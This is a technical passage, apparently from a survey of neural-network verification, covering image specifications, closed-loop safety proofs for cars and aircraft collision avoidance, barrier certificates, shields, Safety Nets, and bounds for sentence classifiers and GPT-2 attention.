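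With a camera, the missing formula can be either the conversion or Φ. If the real-world side of Lemma 2 consists of scenes, the conversion is everything that turns a street into an image, including the light, the weather, the lens and the pedestrian's clothes. If it consists of images, the conversion is only resizing and rescaling, but Φ has to define which images show a pedestrian. For some simple scenes, researchers have modelled the geometry of the camera exactly. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, note that such models don't extend to complex scenes. For example, an image of a road with a car 5 metres ahead also depends on what that car looks like and what else is on the road.

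### No formula for a realistic image

A specification for a camera must also define which images it covers. The obvious choice is every image the camera might deliver in use, a set researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition.

Covering every combination of pixel values instead would be useless, because nearly all of them are random noise with no right answer. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempts to verify a network over all inputs typically fail without producing a useful counterexample.

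The usual substitute is local robustness around each training image, which is a much weaker requirement than "brake if there is a pedestrian". If robustness is checked only for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each pixel value, the check doesn't cover the same scene after the sun comes out and raises every value by 3 steps. If the pedestrian takes a step, pixels that showed a dark coat now show a pale wall, and their values may change by more than 100.

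Widening the neighbourhoods doesn't solve this, because a neighbourhood wide enough to include the pedestrian's next step would also include images in which noise completely covers the pedestrian. Such neighbourhoods allow each pixel to change independently, whereas changes on a road are large and coordinated.

### A generator in place of the camera

One way round the problem is to train a network to generate images and treat it as the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (Sydney Katz led this work, while Guy Katz led Reluplex.) A camera on the right wing of a small Cessna photographs the runway, and software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line (p)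 and its heading error (θ). The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway is easy to state in terms of p, but the network's inputs are pixels. The group therefore trained a generator that takes p, θ and two extra numbers between −1 and 1, and outputs a runway image. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway.

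The group trained the generator against a second network, which learned to distinguish the generator's images from the simulator's. The best generator used layers that most verifiers couldn't process, so the group trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. They also tried training a small generator directly against the second network, but its images showed signs of too little variety. That fault would be dangerous in a proof, because the proof doesn't cover any kind of image that the generator can't produce.

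Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, and two of the four are position and heading. A verifier can bound the steering angle over a range of positions and headings, for every value of the other two inputs. From these bounds, Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and ends up near the centre within a few seconds.

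The generator supplies the conversion from scenes to images that was missing from the three lemmas. The proof now depends on a new environment assumption, that the real camera only delivers images the generator could produce for the same position and heading. Taken literally, this assumption is false, because a generator with four inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible 128-pixel images, and a real photograph will almost never match one of them exactly.

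The group acknowledges this and uses a verifier to find the closest image the generator can make to each training image, then examines the distribution of the distances between them. Letting every generated pixel vary by at least the largest of these distances would extend the proof to all the training images, but it would also give the verifier 128 more inputs. Neither step helps with conditions missing from the training data. If the simulator never showed snow on the runway, the proof will not cover snow, even though the distances will look good.

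Cai and colleagues extended the method to larger networks. They included the aircraft's motion in the network given to the verifier and chained several time steps together, which loses less precision than bounding each step separately. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of possible positions and headings was 175% larger than theirs. They also tried an emergency braking system whose generated images had 24 times as many values. The older method could not prove any starting state safe for this system, while the new one made an analysis possible. They state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

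This is still the most convincing attempt to bridge the gap, because its conclusion is about the aircraft. Its remaining assumption is also specific enough to test by taking new photographs and measuring how far they are from the generator's images. For a city street, however, the generator would need inputs for every pedestrian, vehicle and shadow, and no one has shown that a generator small enough to verify could do this.

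### Concepts defined through captions

Mangal and colleagues try to define the concept itself. Their specification language, Conspec, can express statements such as "in this image, wheels are more strongly present than ears". A domain expert might require this statement to hold whenever a classifier answers "truck", since a classifier that detected ears on a truck would be giving the right answer for the wrong reason.

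The group defined "more strongly present" using CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP turns any image or caption into a list of 512 numbers, and it learned to give matching pairs lists that point in similar directions. To define "metallic", the group wrote several captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and averaged their lists. The strength of the concept in an image is the similarity between the image's list and this average.

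Using this definition directly would require a verifier to analyse CLIP's image network as well as the classifier. The group avoided that by learning a linear map from the classifier's internal representation, also 512 numbers, to CLIP's. The map accounted for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's numbers on test images. The verifier then only has to analyse the computation that follows the classifier's internal representation. The network they tested has only one linear layer after that point, so each check took at most a few seconds, even though the full network is far too large for most verifiers.

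The classifier, a standard image network called ResNet18, sorts photographs into ten classes, such as truck, car and plane, with 96.7% accuracy. The dataset lists 18 attributes for each photograph. The group used these attributes to derive 522 comparisons that should hold, 72 of them for trucks. Most of the comparisons usually held on test photographs of trucks, except those involving text.

Proofs were much harder to get. The group first drew a box around the representations of all the images that the classifier labelled as trucks, and checked whether each comparison held everywhere inside it. They then tried a smaller box based on correctly labelled images, and finally 11 separate boxes based on activation patterns. Violations shrank as the boxes did. For trucks and cars together, every comparison held throughout three of the 21 smallest boxes, but each of the three contained only one point.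 Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as in local robustness proofs. They attribute many of the violations to noise, because a box drawn around real representations also contains combinations of numbers that no photograph produces.

The linear map causes a more serious problem for safety. Suppose someone used Conspec to require a car to brake whenever "pedestrian" is strongly present. The strength of "pedestrian" is calculated from the network's own representation. If the early layers fail to detect a child in dark clothes, the representation contains no sign of the child, the premise is false, and the specification is satisfied while the car drives on. This happens in one of the group's own examples, where the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the photograph itself, but the classifier's representation, mapped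 into CLIP's terms, also came out as "ship".

A Conspec proof can therefore show that the last part of a network uses the information it receives sensibly, but not that the information is correct, and a rule like "stop for pedestrians" depends on correct information. Even for the last part, the proof assumes that CLIP's representation of a pedestrian matches the human concept, and the group could support that assumption only with statistics from test images.

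### A second network as the definition

A more direct approach is to let another network decide what counts as a pedestrian. Mangal and colleagues mention that each concept in Conspec could be a network of its own, and credit the idea to earlier work by Toledo and others. If d(x) is the score of a pedestrian detector and b(x) is the braking score of the car's network, the specification is:

for every image x, if d(x) ≥ 0.5, then b(x) ≥ 0

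A verifier would join the two networks and look for an image with d(x) at least 0.5 and b(x) below zero. VNN-LIB 2.0, a file format released in 2026, can express this, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools in that year's competition could handle most benchmarks written in it. Languages designed for such specifications have less tool support. Cordeiro and colleagues list one, NeSAL, which had no implementation when they wrote in 2025.

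Unlike Conspec's linear map, a separate detector analyses the image independently, so it can detect a child whom the car's network misses. But the proof assumes that the detector is right. If the detector misses 2 pedestrians in 100, the specification requires nothing of the car in those 2 cases. The two networks may also fail on the same images, especially if they were trained on the same photographs, and a verifier would then find no disagreement.

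The set of realistic images is also still undefined. A verifier that can choose any pixels will probably find a pattern of static that the detector classifies as a pedestrian and the car's network does not. Adding a generator could exclude such patterns. But if the generator takes the pedestrian's position as an input, as the runway generator takes the aircraft's, the specification can refer to that position and the detector is no longer needed.

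If a detector is trusted enough to define "pedestrian", the car could also use it directly and brake when it fires. Where this is practical, it would give more protection than a proof that the other network agrees with the detector. However, the detector may be too slow or too large to run in a car, or it may need a sensor that only the test vehicles carry.

### Do concepts have places inside a network?

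All three approaches bring in a concept from outside the network. If a network had a unit that was active exactly when a pedestrian was in view, engineers could refer to that unit directly. The new file format allows conditions on hidden units, so a verifier could already check the rule "if this unit is above 0.5, brake."

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought such units were rare. The AI company Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron (a hidden unit) is not a natural unit for human understanding. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons and trained a second model to separate the concepts.

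In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. The essay estimates that about 90% of these directions in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An apparent jumble is often a concept that grew in stages. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

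The result most relevant to camera images concerns InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first studied these questions. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable until Cammarata retrained it with a better architecture, after which 99% to 100% were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for a weak activation and on what counts as one thing.

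Two studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

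In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John", so people who studied only those texts would have missed what the neuron does.

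One sceptic, inneratom-ai (2026), measured in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls but the number rises, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This suggests that a model's behaviour on any given token depends on a very large number of neurons. It doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test next.

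### What a neuron would need to appear in a specification

Suppose researchers find a neuron in the car's network that responds to pedestrians, and a verifier proves that the car brakes whenever the neuron's activation is above 0.5. To conclude that the car stops for pedestrians, we would also need to know that the activation is above 0.5 whenever a pedestrian is in the way. This is the same requirement as Lemma 2, but for a neuron instead of pixels.

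The recent studies mostly measure whether a neuron responds to only one concept, which would make a high activation good evidence of a pedestrian. Safety depends on the converse, that the neuron activates for every pedestrian. A neuron that responds only to adults facing the camera would count as perfectly selective, but the specification would ignore children and people seen from behind. A neuron that responds to both pedestrians and lamp posts would count as less selective, but it would only make the car brake too often.

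Weak activations are a particular concern. Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions are most precise when a neuron fires strongly. Cammarata reports that a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A distant or half-hidden pedestrian might well produce a weak activation, where the description is least reliable.

A concept may also be spread over several neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. If a network recognises pedestrians in several ways, a specification that names one neuron covers only the cases in which that neuron contributes.

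Before relying on any such finding, researchers would also need to rule out chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper points to similar results in AI, where several popular methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a neuron that seems to detect pedestrians, one alternative is that it responds to pavements, where most of the pedestrians in the training photographs were standing.

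After that, someone would have to measure how often the neuron misses a pedestrian. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses at most one in a million would take about 3 million images of pedestrians without a miss. Retraining the network could change what the neuron does, so someone would have to repeat the measurement for each new version.

A detector trained for the purpose would need the same measurements and would probably do better on them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

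## Checking behaviour over time

A controller's decisions affect its later inputs. When the car in the crosswind steers, it moves, and its sensor then reports a new position. This makes the model and its environment a closed loop. Most of the checks so far look at one decision at a time, so they can find a fault at an input that never comes up in use, or miss a collision that results from a series of decisions that each look sensible.

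### A faulty network that stays on the road

Network B for the car outputs c = −0.85·ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), where z = 2x − y, and x and y are the current and previous sensor readings. It breaks its specification at x = 3.25 and y = −3.25. To produce those readings, the car would have to cross the whole road in a single step.

Suppose that the car starts at rest in the centre. Let p and q be its current and previous positions, e and f the sensor errors in the two readings, and d the next wind shift. The next position is 2p − q + c + d, which gives two cases:

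- If z is zero or negative, c is −z and the positions cancel. The next position is d − 2e + f, which lies between −1.75 and 1.75.
- If z is positive, the next position is 0.3p − 0.15q − 1.7e + 0.85f + d. This equals d − 2e + f plus 0.15z, so it is also never below −1.75.

The car's position therefore never falls below −1.75. To find an upper limit P, we assume the worst value of every term in the second case: the car is at P now, was at −1.75 one step ago, and the wind and sensor errors all push it the same way. Its next position is 0.3P + 1.9. Setting this equal to P gives a limit of about 2.71. A car within these limits stays within them, so it never reaches the edge of the road at 3.

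The sensor readings stay between −2 and 2.97, so the faulty input never occurs. At these readings, c + z is at most 1.19, below the permitted 1.25, so network B meets its specification for every reading that can occur. The specification covered a wider range because the engineers wrote it for any network, without knowing where a particular one would steer the car.

If the weight is −0.84 instead of −0.85, the same calculation gives a limit of 2.81. That network failed the earlier check on the car's next position because the check allowed any two consecutive positions on the road, including opposite edges.

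### Near-collisions despite turn advice

The opposite problem occurs in the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose ten standard properties each concern a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the actual requirement, that the aircraft stay apart. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice immediately. A failure is a near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

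Their program works backwards from all possible near-collisions, which it divides into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have given that advice, then goes back another second from those. If no earlier states remain, that group of near-collisions cannot happen. If the program reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a near-collision.

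There are too many states to run one by one, so the program rounds each state before passing it to a network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. One run then covers every state that rounds to the same values. Because rounding could create a near-collision that the real system would avoid, the program replays each near-collision path on the original networks. If the near-collision disappears, the program tries again with finer steps.

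Bak and Tran set out to prove the system safe, but the program usually found a genuine failure in less than a minute. They describe four:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advice turned it back |
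| 964 | 1,198 | The networks kept advising a right turn until the near-collision |
| 111 | 390 | Late in a 159-second encounter, the advice switched from weak left to strong right as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind |

The last case is probably caused by how the network receives the intruder's bearing. A position directly behind is both −180 and 180 degrees, so a tiny movement there makes the input jump from one end of its range to the other.

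Property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" in certain head-on encounters, covers none of these cases because it applies only when the aircraft using the system flies at 980 feet per second or more. Extending it to lower speeds would not have been enough, since the networks were advising turns shortly before all four near-collisions. In the second case, the turn caused the near-collision. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so the original lookup tables may have the same faults.

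They also simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When the vertical separation was shrinking, there were about seven across all hundred batches. The aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of the simulated near-collisions, so none resembled the third case.

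When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program proved the system safe in 32 minutes. But this proof applies to the networks with rounding, so the aircraft's software would have to include that rounding for the proof to hold. The proof also checks positions only once a second. Two aircraft can get up to 2,400 feet closer in that time, enough to pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

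### Computing the reachable states

A program can also work forwards, from all possible starting states to every state the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. For network B, taking the worst value of each term separately gives these limits on the car's position:

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.50 | 1.73 |
| 3 | −1.75 | 2.31 |
| 4 | −1.75 | 2.55 |
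| 5 | −1.75 | 2.67 |
| 6 | −1.75 | 2.70 |

The highest position approaches 2.71 but never reaches it, so the calculation could go on forever. The first six rows give a proof that covers only six steps.

The limits are also wider than necessary because they combine extremes that cannot occur together. The last row combines a position near 2.67 with a position of −1.75 one step before, but a car at −1.75 can get no further than 1.75 in one step. The excess does little harm here, but in a less stable system each step can enlarge it until the limits are useless, which researchers call the wrapping effect.

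Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this effect for a simulated rover that a neural network steers past an obstacle. They looked for all the states from which sensor errors could lead to a crash. NNV 2.0, a tool that passes whole sets of states from one step to the next, computed a set 1.9 times as large as theirs over a time horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large over two and a half seconds.

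Their own method places a grid over the states and gives each point a score, which is the closest the rover would come to a crash under the worst possible sensor errors. The program calculates the scores backwards in time, using the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output when its readings are wrong. The scores are numerical approximations, so the guarantee depends on the grid being fine enough. The rover has only three state variables (its two coordinates and its heading), yet one calculation used 100 million points, with 100 values for each variable and for time. At the same resolution, six variables would need a trillion points, not counting the time steps.

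Lin and colleagues also studied a version of the camera-guided taxiing problem. They treated the image network as a sensor that reports position and heading with errors inside fixed limits. When the limits cover 99.68% of the errors on test images, the aircraft stays on the runway for the 20 seconds they analysed. When the limits cover 99.7%, it might leave the runway, but they found other settings for the steering formula that were safe. This turns the embedding gap into an assumption about the size of the network's errors. The assumption is false for about three in a thousand test images, and weather not shown in those images could cause larger errors.

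### Invariants and decreasing functions

The limits of −1.75 and 2.71 for network B define an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside it. An invariant covers any number of steps with an argument about just one. To prove a system safe, it must meet three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From every state inside it, the next state is also inside it.

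The hard part is finding a suitable set. For the car and the network with the weight of −0.84, a set with positions from −1.75 to 2.81 works. The larger, more obvious set of all pairs of positions on the road fails because some of those pairs lead off the road.

An invariant shows that something bad never happens. To show that a system also reaches its goal, engineers look for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling until the system gets there. Suppose the wind stops shifting and the sensor becomes exact. For network B, a suitable function is V = |p| + 0.3|q|. If z is positive, the next position is 0.3p − 0.15q, so the new value of V is at most 0.6|p| + 0.15|q|, which is at most 0.6V. If z is zero or negative, the next position is 0 and V falls even faster. V is at most 3.9 anywhere on the road, so after ten steps the car is within 2.5 centimetres of the centre.

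### Learned certificates

For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to represent the invariant. This network, called a barrier certificate, takes a state and outputs a number that is zero or more inside the proposed set and negative outside. Training fits the three conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must check that they hold everywhere. The training does not have to be reliable, provided that this check is sound.

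*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a system moving continuously can leave a set only through its boundary. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, that boundary is flat. The program takes one point inside the set and one outside, then repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds the boundary. It then follows the boundary through neighbouring pieces all the way round. In each piece, it looks for a boundary point where the system is moving outwards, which would make the certificate invalid. It also checks that the boundary does not cut through the starting states or the unsafe states.

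Of the 24 certificates tested, 17 were valid and 7 were not, so the check could not safely be skipped. Checking a certificate with 32 hidden units took 4 seconds for a system with two state variables, but checking one with only 20 hidden units took five and a half hours for a system with six.

Sometimes engineers want a certificate before they have settled on a controller. The third condition then becomes "from every state inside the set, some control keeps the system inside", and the certificate is called a control barrier function. The standard file format for verifiers cannot express this "some". *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) solves this for systems whose motion depends linearly on the control. In these systems the best control is always at one end of its range, so the program can calculate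 it instead of searching for it.

The program bounds the certificate and its slope with linear expressions, and splits the state space wherever the bounds are too loose. It checked one certificate in 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general solver, took more than ten minutes. It checked a certificate with 512 hidden units in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The slowest check was for a certificate with only 128 hidden units. It took 36 minutes and split the state space into three million pieces, so the number of hidden units is a poor guide to how long a check will take.

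The number of state variables is usually the main obstacle. The certificates in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition had 2 to 6 inputs. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports faster checks of learned Lyapunov functions on six systems. However, it also reports that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables and that very large systems remain a fundamental challenge.

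The main exception is *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), which certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method works for monotone systems, in which higher values now never lead to lower values later. In some models of traffic, for example, adding cars to one road never reduces the number on any road later. If only high values are dangerous, as with traffic jams, the worst state in any box of states is the corner where every value is highest. One simulator run from that corner can then show whether every state in the box is safe. Under certain conditions on how the method divides the states, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

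Few controllers have this structure. The car with network B does not, because a higher previous position can lead to a lower next one. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings usually track upper and lower limits for each variable, much like interval arithmetic, so the results can be just as loose. Monotonicity is also another assumption about the environment, usually based on knowledge of the physics.

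### Shields

Engineers can also add a shield, a program that checks each of the model's decisions while the system is running and replaces any that could lead to harm. For the car, the shield could enforce the specification directly. At x = 3.25 and y = −3.25, network B outputs −8.2875 but the specification requires less than −8.5, so the shield might output −8.6 instead. Engineers would then not need to verify the network, because the safety proof applies to the shield's output.

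This is easy for the car because one formula gives the safe outputs for every reading. In most systems, a shield must act well before the last moment. A car travelling at 20 metres per second will hit an obstacle 10 metres ahead even if it brakes at full strength, so the shield has to keep the system in states where a safe option still exists. A verified control barrier function describes these states. The scores from a reachability calculation can also be used for this. The model controls the system while the score is well above zero, and the shield takes over as the score approaches zero.

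But this switching rule guarantees safety only if the shield receives the true state of the system. Lin and colleagues leave to future work how to design the best safety controller under sensor error. A shield meant to stop a car for pedestrians also has to detect them, so it has the same embedding gap as the network it protects.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net combines a neural network with a small lookup table that overrides the network where it might be wrong. Researchers developed the idea for aircraft collision avoidance, where the full table is too big for onboard computers. The first version, from 2021, divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the full table throughout each box. Where the verifiers could not prove agreement, the system used the table. The two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8%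 of cases.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, replaced these proofs with exhaustive testing. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
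| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

In flight, the system would round each state to the nearest grid point, so its advice would always match the table's advice for that point. The 2021 version's proofs also covered the states between grid points.

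Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that the real collision-avoidance system would need, but that system covers many more states. A fairer comparison is a plain list of the best advice at each grid point. At one byte per point, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Net in both cases, and would give exactly the same advice. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more efficiently would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. The networks might save more space with a full-sized table, but this has not yet been shown.

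A Safety Net also inherits any faults in the table. Christensen and colleagues' specification requires only that the network match the table, so a separate closed-loop analysis would have to show that following the table keeps aircraft apart. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, so it leaves out encounters like those in which Bak and Tran found near-collisions.

### Monitors that leave time to act

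A monitor for the environment assumptions is useful only if the system can still act safely after an alarm. Suppose the wind shifts by 1.25 in one step, when the assumed limit is 1. If the car has stayed within network B's invariant, it ends up at most 2.96 metres from the centre, still on the road, and a wind gauge could then trigger a stop. A car whose network used the full range its specification allows could already be off the road, at 3.25 metres. If shifts of 1.25 continued, the maximum distance from the centre under network B would rise to 3.13 metres, so the car would have to respond to the alarm soon.

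Lin and colleagues calculated such a time limit for a lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. They assumed that its position error grows by 0.1 metres for every second it drives in the dark, and that turning on the headlights resets the error to zero. Keeping the lights on would be safest but would use a lot of energy, so they calculated, for each state, how long the rover can drive in the dark before it must turn on the lights to stay safe. The rover turns on its lights when this time runs out, which happens slightly earlier with a neural network than with the controller that the network imitates. If the error grew faster than assumed, the rover would turn on its lights too late.

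### Systems that keep learning

A proof applies to one set of weights. If a model keeps learning after deployment, someone must check every new version or show that the changes cannot affect the result.

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) describes agents that check their plans after each change. Each plan has a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. In one example, a rover on another planet collects samples and a second rover carries them to a lander, which sends data to Earth. Engineers verify the plans before launch. If an agent later changes its plan and the new version fails the check, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

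The check searches every combination of states that the agents can reach together. The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are at most 12 combinations. Ten agents with three states each would have up to 59,049. Gordon found two ways to avoid repeating the full search after a change. Some kinds of change can never break certain kinds of property, so they need no check. For the rest, Gordon's programs recheck only what the change could affect, and one program was up to half a billion times faster than starting again.

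Whether a change to a plan can violate a requirement depends on the kind of change. Suppose that the second rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting. If a plan meets this requirement, deleting a step cannot violate it, because the agents can then do only things they could already do, but adding a step might. If the requirement is that every sample eventually arrives, deleting a step can also violate it, because it may remove the only route.

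Retraining a neural network can alter every weight slightly, so there is rarely a small part to recheck. But an invariant with some margin can still hold after a small change. If a retrained version of network B never differs from the original by more than 0.17 on any permitted reading, the effect on the car is no worse than an extra wind shift of 0.17. The upper limit rises to 2.99 metres, so the car stays on the road. To check this, the verifier only has to bound the difference between two networks with the same structure, which the new file format for verifiers can express. If the difference is larger, the verifier can try to prove the old invariant again for the new network. If that fails too, someone has to find a new invariant, which takes the most work.

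Rechecking is also quick when there are few enough inputs to list. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, running HCAS on every grid point would take less than a minute, and VCAS about half an hour. Training the networks took 77 and 269 hours. The car's shield needs no recheck because its guarantee does not depend on the network's weights.

If a new version fails its check, the system must run something else. Gordon leaves the repair of faulty plans to future research. The simplest option is to keep the last version that passed, but if the system started learning because conditions had changed, that version's proof may rest on assumptions that are no longer true.

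## Language models and agents

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. It is a network with fixed weights, so in principle a verifier could treat it like any other. The difficulty is in defining the relevant inputs, which is the same embedding gap that arises with images. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that ask for medical advice.

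For images, verifiers fall back on checking small changes to each pixel. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on the classifiers that guard chatbots against manipulation, points out that text has no comparable neighbourhood of similar inputs. Changing one letter, from "now" to "not", can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

### Boxes around sentences

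One way around this is to have a large model turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then verify a small classifier that reads the list. Marco Casadio and three colleagues used this approach for safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition described by Ladner and colleagues. One of its two classifiers recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other is meant for medical chatbots, which can give harmful advice.

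The designers made each verification task as follows:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise and produce variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase it.
2. Turn every variant into 30 numbers with an embedding model, Sentence-BERT.
3. Find the lowest and highest value of each number across the variants. These limits define a box in 30 dimensions.
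4. Ask the verifier to prove that every point in the box gets the right label.

Each classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and 2 outputs, or about 4,200 parameters. The two best verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 1,080 boxes within the 20-second limit for each. They proved the required property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The designers had trained the classifiers on the worst points that a search could find in such boxes, yet 61% of the boxes failed. The failures were easy to find, since even the deliberately basic tool SuperSimple found all 662.

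A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a question had two variants, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box around them would also contain (0, 1), which might belong to no sentence, or to a sentence about something else that deserves a different label. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, so a few dozen variants leave nearly all of it empty. A proof covers only the box, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. We therefore can't read the 39% as the share of questions the classifier handles safely, or the 61% as the share an attacker could exploit.

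The proofs also cover only what happens after Sentence-BERT has processed the sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs to larger systems. That seems sensible, but a chatbot that receives the screened inputs would itself remain unverified.

### Bounds for GPT-type models

To verify the large model itself, a verifier has to bound the output of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each token gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. If two tokens both have the value 10, their average is 10 whatever the weights are. But if the verifier records only that each weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and not that the weights add up to 1, it can only bound the output between 9 and 11.

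A zonotope avoids this loss by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If the weights are 0.5 + 0.05u and 0.5 − 0.05u, with u anywhere from −1 to 1, the unknown cancels and the output is exactly 10. Real attention is harder because the weights come from exponentials of products of uncertain quantities, and each approximation loosens the bounds. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming*, the errors build up across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be useful. One alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a probabilistic guarantee from the results. It works for large transformers but requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs.

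*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a kind of zonotope to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to prove that statements about attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own set of weights, hold when the numbers that represent the input change by up to a small limit ε. In the model's second layer, with ε at 0.001, it proved one kind of statement in 47.9% of 480 cases, which came from only five text samples. CROWN, a standard bounding method, succeeded in one case (0.2%).

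The permitted changes are tiny. Replacing a word probably changes the embedding by much more than 0.001, so the certified range may not include any other sentence. The proofs also cover only single attention heads, not the model's choice of next token.

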